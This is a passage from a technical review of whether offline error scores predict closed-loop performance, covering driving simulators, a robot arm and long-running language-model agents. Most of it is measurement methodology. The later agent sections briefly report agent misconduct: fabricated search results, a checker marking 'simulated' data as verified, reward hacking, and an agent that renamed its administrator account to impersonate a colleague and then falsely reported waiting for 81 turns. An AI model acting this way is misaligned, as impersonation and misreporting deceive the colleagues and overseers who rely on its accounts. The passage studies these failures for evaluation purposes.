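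The correlation rose to 0.54 when the validation recordings included the car recovering after random noise had pushed it off course. It rose to 0.77 when they came from three cameras, two of which faced 30 degrees to the left and right. Those side views resemble what the front camera would see if the car had turned away from its path.

Other error measures also improved the correlation, even on the original front-camera recordings. It was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for a measure based only on whether the network and the expert both steer left, right or straight on. It was 0.64 for *thresholded relative error*, the share of frames on which the network's angle differs from the expert's by more than a set fraction of the expert's angle. Weighting errors by speed or adding them up over consecutive steps did not improve the correlation.

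Codevilla and colleagues also tried choosing models as a developer would, by picking the one with the lowest error. In twelve comparisons, the network with the lowest squared error drove best six times, and the one with the lowest thresholded relative error drove best ten times. In the training town, for example, a network trained on 5 hours of driving had a lower squared error than one trained on 25 hours, but it completed 60% of its trips, while the 25-hour network completed 76%.

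Two of the models had similar average prediction errors but drove very differently. One completed most trials, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Both often deviated from the expert's steering, and their predictions looked alike over most of the recording. But the model that crashed made one large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

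In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. The networks in the 2018 study controlled only the steering, while the automated driver handled the throttle and brake. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that drives from camera and laser-scanner data, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. They used CARLA's *driving score*, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Thresholded relative error correlated with this score at 0.56, and the left, right or straight measure at only 0.22.

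They proposed giving more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran each image through the network several times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measured how much the answers varied. A weighted combination of error measures reached a correlation of 0.69, compared with about 0.61 for the best older measure. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between several separately trained networks.

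This only partly solves the problem. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights in their formula, so the correlation may be lower for new models. Some of the 82 variants were also networks with 10% to 30% of their units switched off during driving, which produces a wider range of quality than an auditor would normally see. In tests with small remote-controlled vehicles, the uncertainty-weighted error did best in short staged scenarios, but plain error over steering and throttle correlated better with the driving score on a longer outdoor route.

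### Better imitation and worse driving on nuPlan

In the CARLA studies, lower error tended to go with better driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The paper tested *planners*, which receive the exact positions of the road and other vehicles instead of camera images and output a path. nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds. Its closed-loop score covers 15 seconds of simulated driving and accounts for collisions, progress, leaving the road, speeding and comfort. The surrounding vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car by a simple rule.

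The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |

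For the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the score in reacting traffic is about −0.8. A high open-loop score means close imitation, so planners that imitated more closely tended to drive worse. PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score, although it receives no information about other road users. It extends the car's recent motion along the centre of the lane. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a rule more than twenty years old that follows the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead.

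The open-loop score is flawed because it depends partly on sections of the planned path that don't affect how the car drives. nuPlan's steering controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by taking the paths from PDM-Closed and using a small network to make everything after two seconds look more like human driving. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When they also corrected the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell to 58.

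The success of the rule-based planners is weaker evidence about learned driving in general. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari et al., 2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, points out that the reacting vehicles follow a rule similar to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. IDM also beat every purely learned planner in replayed traffic, but only by three points. All the planners had perfect information about their surroundings, unlike a car on the road.

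A system that predicts where other vehicles will go can show the same mismatch. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) connected several motion predictors to planners and found that more accurate predictors did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, a version with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

One response to these results was to score a planned path by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the human's path. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that does this with real camera and laser-scanner recordings. The policy sees the scene once and plans the next four seconds. A simple model of the car then follows this plan on a map while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

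no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The whole score is 0 if the car hits another road user through its own fault or leaves the drivable area, and it is halved if the car hits a static object. Progress is relative to the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover. A safe, comfortable plan that covers 80% of this distance scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the same plan brings the car too close to another vehicle, it scores 0.50. A stationary car that plans not to move can still score 7/12, or 0.58.

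The benchmark leaves out easy scenes. Before filtering, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79%, not far below the human drivers' 91%. On the remaining scenes, it scored 22% and the humans 95%. A network given only the car's own motion and the direction to take scored 66%, and networks that used sensor data scored about 84%.

The NAVSIM team compared its new score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. For every type of planner, the NAVSIM score tracked closed-loop performance better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. However, its formula reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score, so some agreement was to be expected. The team also warned that a high NAVSIM score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, because the other vehicles don't react and errors cannot accumulate. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey,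 therefore classifies the original NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation.

Comparing against a different simulator is a harder test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where traffic reacts to the car. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each violation, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, so a car that finishes a route but hits two vehicles scores 0.36.

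Displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the human's, did not predict this score. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of ρ = −0.36 for seven methods (p = 0.43), although the value calculated from the seven pairs of numbers in their paper is about −0.14. The NAVSIM score predicted it much better, with ρ = 0.90 for eight methods (p = 0.002).

Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few methods. The rough 95% interval for displacement error is −0.9 to 0.6, so a strong relationship in the expected direction is still possible. The interval for the NAVSIM score is about 0.5 to 0.98, but much of that correlation comes from the three methods that were weakest on both benchmarks. Among the other five, ρ is 0.6, which is the relevant figure for someone choosing between good systems.

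The numbers also come from several papers with different sensors, network sizes and training data. Most closed-loop scores come from a single evaluation, and Wang and colleagues estimate that repeated runs of one model vary by about 5 points. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. The Hydra-NeXt system scores 65.89 if slow driving reduces the driving score and 73.86 if Bench2Drive reports speed separately.

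SafeDrive's results differ most clearly between the two benchmarks. Of the eight systems, it scores best on NAVSIM's collision, road and safety-margin measures and ranks third overall, but it ranks only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which they say incurs penalties for slowness. Their data don't fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than two of the systems that overtake it on Bench2Drive, and the driving scores in this comparison come from the version that reports speed separately. The cause of the reversal remains unclear.

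Neither a good NAVSIM score nor a good driving score directly measures safety, so an auditor should also check what a closed-loop score rewards. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a driving system on 36 routes with and without a term that encourages progress. Removing the term cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the driving score fell from 63.6 to 53.1 because the car completed less of its routes.

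Scores on the original NAVSIM are now close to the ceiling, which leaves little room to separate the best systems. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a camera-based planner and 94.8 for human drivers. The second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds a stage in which the policy plans again from artificial images of the scene four seconds later, including views from shifted and rotated positions. The combined score from both stages correlates strongly with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, particularly for learned planners.

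### Scaling up one model family

Step-by-step accuracy tracks driving performance much more closely when developers enlarge one type of model without changing its design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a technical report from the self-driving company Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters. They tested a series of these models in 30-second closed-loop simulations, in which some of the other vehicles could react. As training compute increased, the open-loop loss and the number of failed scenarios both fell, each roughly following a power law. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because the models in those studies also differed in design and training objective, but they did not test this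 explanation by varying the design.

The paper's definition of failure makes agreement with the open-loop loss more likely. A scenario counts as failed if the car collides, makes much more progress than the human driver did, or makes much less. The last two conditions measure imitation of the human, as the open-loop loss does. A count of collisions alone could follow a different curve.

The trend also doesn't show that loss can distinguish between two models trained with the same compute, because more training may improve both scores independently. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that closed-loop driving improved as the training set grew, though cloned policies levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. To test whether the error score provides any information beyond the effect of more data, an auditor needs several models trained on the same amount of data.

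### A robot arm that did not start

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) made this comparison on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling tested four kinds of policy: ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5. The last two start from pretrained models. Each was trained on 12 to 200 human demonstrations. Cowling scored 82 saved versions, or checkpoints, on 25 demonstrations kept out of training, and compared these scores with the results of 930 attempts on the robot. The main measure, *action error*, was the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions.

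Within each kind of policy, lower action error correlated with higher success, with ρ between −0.23 and −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations alone would have produced almost the same correlations. For ACT, the observed correlation was −0.88, and the number of demonstrations alone would have given −0.89. Among checkpoints that were trained on the same demonstrations and differed only in random seed, action error did not predict which would do better.

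Among the five groups of policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error mostly succeeded less often (ρ = +0.90 between error and success rate), nearly the reverse of what a developer would hope for. Cowling counted Diffusion Policy as two of these groups, one trained on the original demonstrations and the other on the same demonstrations with the idle time at the start of each cut out. Diffusion Policy with the original demonstrations had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of its 110 attempts.

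In 96% of those attempts, the arm never left its resting position. SmolVLA also failed to start in 47% of attempts, while ACT and π0.5 always started. Testing on held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the human always moved the arm eventually. Staying still could even raise a policy's score, because it was the correct action in the idle frames at the beginning.

Cutting the idle frames from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success in matched comparisons from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The retrained policies' validation scores looked slightly worse, but they are not directly comparable with the original policies' scores because Cowling had also cut the idle frames from the retrained policies' validation data.

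The action error predicted success once the arm was moving. For SmolVLA, its correlation with success was −0.81 among the attempts in which the arm started moving, but its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal errors and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the attempts that started, but in 38% and 73% of all attempts. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts, although their action errors differed by only about 1%.

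For some policies, the usual training loss was even less reliable than action error. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by repairing demonstrations that the training program has corrupted, and their loss measures how well they do this at every level of corruption. On held-out data, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. A developer who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss would have stopped at the first saved checkpoint every time.

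The study has one author and tests one task on one arm. Its least secure result is the reversed ranking across policies. Action error is measured over one executed chunk of actions, which is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. Errors grow with distance into the future, so this measure favors Diffusion Policy over ACT. With only five groups, a correlation of 0.90 or stronger in either direction would also arise by chance about one time in twelve. The finding that policies failed to start does not depend on this comparison, but dim lighting may have contributed to the failures. Some of the same Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 attempts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in the main tests, which used dim light.

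### Four causes of the mismatch

*The demonstrations leave out some situations.* This is the usual explanation from the theory of compounding errors. The side-camera result supports it, since adding views from off the expert's path nearly doubled the correlation between steering error and success. Dauner and colleagues give an example where PDM-Open starts in the same lane as the human, compounds its own errors and leaves the road. The robot arm's resting position is a different kind of gap, because the demonstrations include frames of the arm at rest but none in which it has stayed there too long. An auditor can partly fill such gaps by adding off-path images or recordings of recoveries to the test set, but has to guess where the policy will go.

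*An average gives little weight to rare decisive moments.* Codevilla and colleagues compared three networks that classified real dashcam footage as accelerating, braking, or turning left or right. Their overall accuracy ranged from 78% to 83%, and on straight driving all three were right about 90% of the time. In turns, the weakest was right 32% of the time and the strongest 51%. According to the NAVSIM team, about three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, involve simple straight driving. Networks that had no view of the road achieved some of the lowest displacement errors on it. An auditor can reduce this problem in an open-loop test by reporting difficult moments separately. Cowling cites work on robot arms in which scoring only the critical parts of a task improved the score's correlation with success.

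*Displacement error penalises good alternatives.* IDM sometimes chose a different lane from the human and drove safely along it, which gave it a low open-loop score. Squared error can even rank a crash above safe driving. Suppose half of human drivers pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half one metre to the right. A policy that always passes on the left matches half of them exactly and is two metres from the others, so its mean squared error is 2. A policy that drives straight at the obstacle is one metre from everyone, so its mean squared error is 1. Scoring plans for collisions and progress, as NAVSIM does, avoids this problem without a full closed-loop test.

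A policy may rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this *causal misidentification*, though *causal confusion* is the more common name. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical result as low open-loop loss followed by poor closed-loop performance. The cue predicts the action in recorded data because the expert produced both. When the policy is in use, its own behaviour produces the cue, which can then stop predicting what the expert would do.

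*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the *copycat problem*, in which the misleading cue is the previous action. A policy that sees a short history of observations can work out what the expert just did and repeat it. If a human driver changes the steering angle noticeably on only 5% of frames, a policy that always repeats the last angle is right on the other 95%. In an open-loop test, the last angle is always the human's, so each mistake lasts only one frame. In closed loop, the last angle is the policy's own, so the car would hold its first angle until it left the road.

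The *inertia problem* works the same way with the car's speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) attributed some failures of cloned driving policies to biased data and the lack of a causal model. A stopped car in the recordings usually stays stopped, so a policy can learn to predict no movement whenever the car's speed is zero. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, and then moves off. A policy that predicts "stay stopped" on every frame is right 299 times out of 300, but once the car has stopped, it never drives again. Cowling compares this problem to the arm's failure to start.

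Researchers disagree about how separate this fourth cause is from the first. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that rejects causal confusion as an explanation and attributes the same failures to the change in the situations the policy meets. It also reports that each known case has needed its own remedy, unless DAgger is used, which is resource-intensive. The distinction affects the choice of remedy because a larger set of similar demonstrations may fill some gaps but will also contain many more frames in which a stopped car stays stopped.

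An auditor can test whether a network relies on a misleading cue by changing only that cue. If the network receives an image of a green light and an empty road, its decision to move off should not depend on whether the car has been stationary for one second or thirty. This is an open-loop test, but it needs deliberately constructed inputs and a good guess about which cue to change.

### Uses of an open-loop score

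Open-loop scores are still useful for monitoring training. In Cowling's study, ACT's action error on new demonstrations stopped falling after 20% to 40% of training, while Diffusion Policy's was still falling at the end when it was trained on 100 or more demonstrations. Cowling also recommends using action error to detect faulty training runs, which show up as outliers. For policies trained by repairing corrupted data, developers should track the error of the final actions instead of the loss.

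Within one model family, a falling loss is reasonable evidence that more data or compute is helping, as Waymo's results suggest. A lower loss is weak evidence for choosing between different designs or between policies trained on the same data. Cowling advises against using held-out error even to decide which policies to test on the robot, because the policy with the lowest error performed worst in that study. A high error is not decisive either, since IDM and PDM-Closed had the worst open-loop scores on nuPlan but drove better than every purely learned planner.

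An auditor who wants to rely on an open-loop score can first check it against a sample of closed-loop runs. The sample should include several policies of similar quality, because a correlation driven by a few very bad policies may not hold among the rest. The auditor should also record failures to start separately. Cowling proposes testing for these by showing each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within the first second. Nobody has yet shown that this test predicts how often the real arm starts.

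## Experiments with language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent turns text into more text, some of which a program carries out as commands, whereas cars and robot arms turn images into movements. Researchers can run such an agent in closed loop thousands of times on ordinary computers. They can also edit the record of the agent's past actions and see how its next action changes, which tests compounding error more directly than experiments with cars or robot arms can.

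### From one answer to many turns

A language model that answers one question at a time can be audited much like a classifier. The auditor chooses the question and compares the model's single answer with a key. Each part of the answer depends on the parts before it, but the auditor scores the finished answer as one output. The answer doesn't affect the next question, so the auditor can estimate an error rate and a margin of error from ten thousand independent questions, just as they could for an X-ray classifier from ten thousand X-rays.

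The same model becomes a policy when a program carries out its outputs and adds the results to its next input. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task, in which the agent has to find homework submissions in an email inbox, run each student's program, and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software, using the latest version if a student sent several. If the agent downloads one student's older version by mistake, it can do every later step correctly and still enter the wrong grade. The mistake can affect later steps because the wrong file is now in the agent's folder, and because the transcript, which the model receives again at every turn, may now contain the model's own statement that this is the right file.

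Some benchmarks test tool use in open loop, which means they give the model a fixed transcript and score the next tool call it proposes without executing it. Li and colleagues argue that a reliable assessment has to execute the calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, reports that leading models choose single tool calls comparatively well but do much worse when they must keep track of a situation over several turns. It also cites a study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on less than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other interactions, although the model's input still contained the information it needed.

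### Accuracy over a long run

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly or makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. To isolate the third cause, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that gives the model both the knowledge and the plan. The model receives the knowledge as a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The plan comes as one word per turn, and the model looks up each word's number and adds it to a running total.

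Sinha and colleagues measured *task accuracy*, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and *turn accuracy*, the share of runs in which the model updates its total correctly in a given turn, even if the total was already wrong. Turn accuracy therefore reflects only new mistakes, made in states that the model's own earlier answers produced.

Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were tested and told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take about 69 turns to fall below 50%. Because turn accuracy declined over the run, the formula p^T, with p measured on the first turn, would badly overestimate how long these models can continue without a mistake.

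The decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The length of the history and the difficulty of the next sum stayed the same, so the errors were the likely cause of the further drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to predict a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

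Larger models stayed accurate for more turns when the history contained no errors, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Like smaller models, though, they became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than continue the pattern of the earlier text. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the input also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

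Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. Among 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

An auditor can test other agents the same way, by inserting a mistake into a transcript and measuring how often the next step is right. Like the side cameras in the driving experiments, the edited transcripts cover situations away from the correct path, but the auditor has to guess which mistakes the agent will make. The running-total task is also simpler than most work, and its main score gives no credit for correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, though they also report self-conditioning on three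 more realistic agent benchmarks.

### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures task length by how long a skilled human takes. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, and that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans.

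Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time. Success then declines with task length in the way that radioactivity declines with time. If h is the half-life, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The longest task that the agent can complete with success rate p is

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

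This is the p^T model with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would succeed on half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. For a 99% success rate, its tasks could last only about 52 seconds (60 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.87 minutes). For 99.9%, they could last about five seconds.

Ord compared this model with METR's results from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Across six agents, the constant-rate curve fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. Ord took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of which can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But Ord had not run a formal statistical comparison, and all the tasks came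 from one suite of mainly software and research work.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a *Weibull* curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. In February 2026, Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted that the failure rate was probably not constant.

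The table applies this to an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. The last column uses METR's logistic curve, with the slope set so that the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks.

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest task at 90% success | 9.1 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
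| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

There is not enough data to choose between these curves for high success rates. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data. Ord describes 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

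METR (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well, but a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. The comparison also showed that a few failures on easy tasks can strongly affect the estimates. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

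Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming how a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, although it rose steadily elsewhere. This also conflicts with a constant failure rate, under which an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of half-hour tasks (0.9^15). The half-life model is therefore a rough guide near an agent's 50% horizon and a poor basis for promising 99% reliability.

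METR's curves compare the final results of different tasks, and Ord notes in his original paper that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate fall with task length. A falling rate therefore does not show that agents become more reliable as a run goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and three hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each kind of task, but overall it succeeds on 46% of one-hour tasks and 32% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would predict 21% for two hours. For the same reason, these fits do not contradict Sinha and colleagues, who followed individual runs from turn to turn and found that mistakes became more frequent.

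The horizons are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This reassures forecasters, but an auditor deciding whether to trust an agent with a two-hour job needs to know the horizon itself.

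METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, therefore extends the range. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. A horizon measured on software tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide to an agent's reliability in other work.

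### Where errors enter failed runs

An auditor cannot tell from a success rate when a run went wrong or whether the agent could have noticed. To find this out, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, the step at which the failure became visible, and any evidence before that step that contradicted the fault.

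In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions that an agent made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search that the agent had never made.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. An agent received the evidence and never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19, which together make up 88% of the 68. In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

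An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Some response, usually a retry or a new plan, followed in 34, but none fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

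Claude, a language model, made all the annotations behind these numbers, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how often it agrees with human annotators on the same questions. They could compare its results only with existing human labels, which mark the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs. Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of that mistake in 59% of the runs. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. An earlier origin is not necessarily an error, because a wrong assumption can enter the plan before an agent acts on it.

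The instruction to record the earliest relevant fault also favours early positions. Many of the runs were short. In the two systems that supplied the 88 runs, the median lengths were 33 and 9 steps, so the point 18% of the way through a typical run is about the sixth step in one system and the second in the other.

The most serious limit is that the sample contains only failures. If an agent notices a fault, repairs it and finishes the task, the run counts as a success and is excluded from the sample. A system that repairs 90% of its faults and one that repairs none could therefore produce samples that look equally bad. The study cannot estimate how often agents recover, and finding no full repairs among 95 failures is close to what this selection would produce anyway. Agents may also often ignore evidence in successful runs. To measure recovery, an auditor would have to annotate a random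 sample of all runs, or insert faults deliberately and count how many the agent repairs.

An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the program that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and determines when to stop. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 58 runs of one system, without relying on Claude's annotations, and found that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The existing labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. A success rate therefore measures the model and its harness together, and an auditor should count such crashes separately from the model's own mistakes.

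### Scoring outcomes, trajectories and repeated runs

*Outcome scoring* checks only the final result. Each of the 108 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark has its own script that checks the state of the software afterwards, for example whether every student has the right grade. These checks are quick and give the same result every time. But an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task, a problem known as *reward hacking*. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for this in its runs before publishing a result.

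An outcome check can also miss harm done during a run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A script that checks only for the code and the server would record an ordinary failure. If the other colleague had known the answer, the same script could have recorded a success even though the account still had the wrong name.

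*Trajectory scoring* examines the whole run, so it can find such actions. Because people read long transcripts slowly, researchers often use a language model as the judge. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs and had a model assign each failure to one or more of seven causes. On 40 runs, they measured agreement using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.84 between the judge and human experts but only 0.61 among the experts, so the human labels used to check the judge were themselves uncertain. As tasks became longer, errors in planning and memory made up a larger share of the failures.

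That benchmark defines the length of a task as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. If an agent repeats a failed action 40 times in an eight-action task, the run is long but the task is still short. A per-step score that counted the 40 repetitions as separate decisions would give them far more weight than the mistake that caused them.

*Repeated-run scoring* gives the agent the same task several times, because a language model usually chooses its outputs partly at random. An auditor can count a task as passed if the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, or only if it succeeds in all k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chances are:

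- at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- success every time: p^k

With p = 0.5 and six attempts, the agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and a 2% chance of succeeding every time. The first measure is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model is capable of something dangerous, or to a user who can check each result and discard the bad ones. The second is useful for work in which every run counts, such as paying invoices, where a failed run may send money to the wrong people.

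An agent's average success rate over many tasks does not determine how many it passes at least once in several attempts, or how many it passes every time. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each mixed task, its average is 50%, but in six attempts it would pass 66% of the tasks at least once and 34% every time. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same average, but would pass 98% at least once and 2% every time.

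Repeated attempts at one task also provide less information than attempts at different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by treating runs of the same model on the same task as correlated. In the GPT-5 example, the correlation is two-thirds, so an auditor learns about as much about the average success rate from six attempts at one task as from 1.4 attempts at separate tasks. METR runs each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs per model, but precision depends much more on the number of different tasks than on the number of runs.

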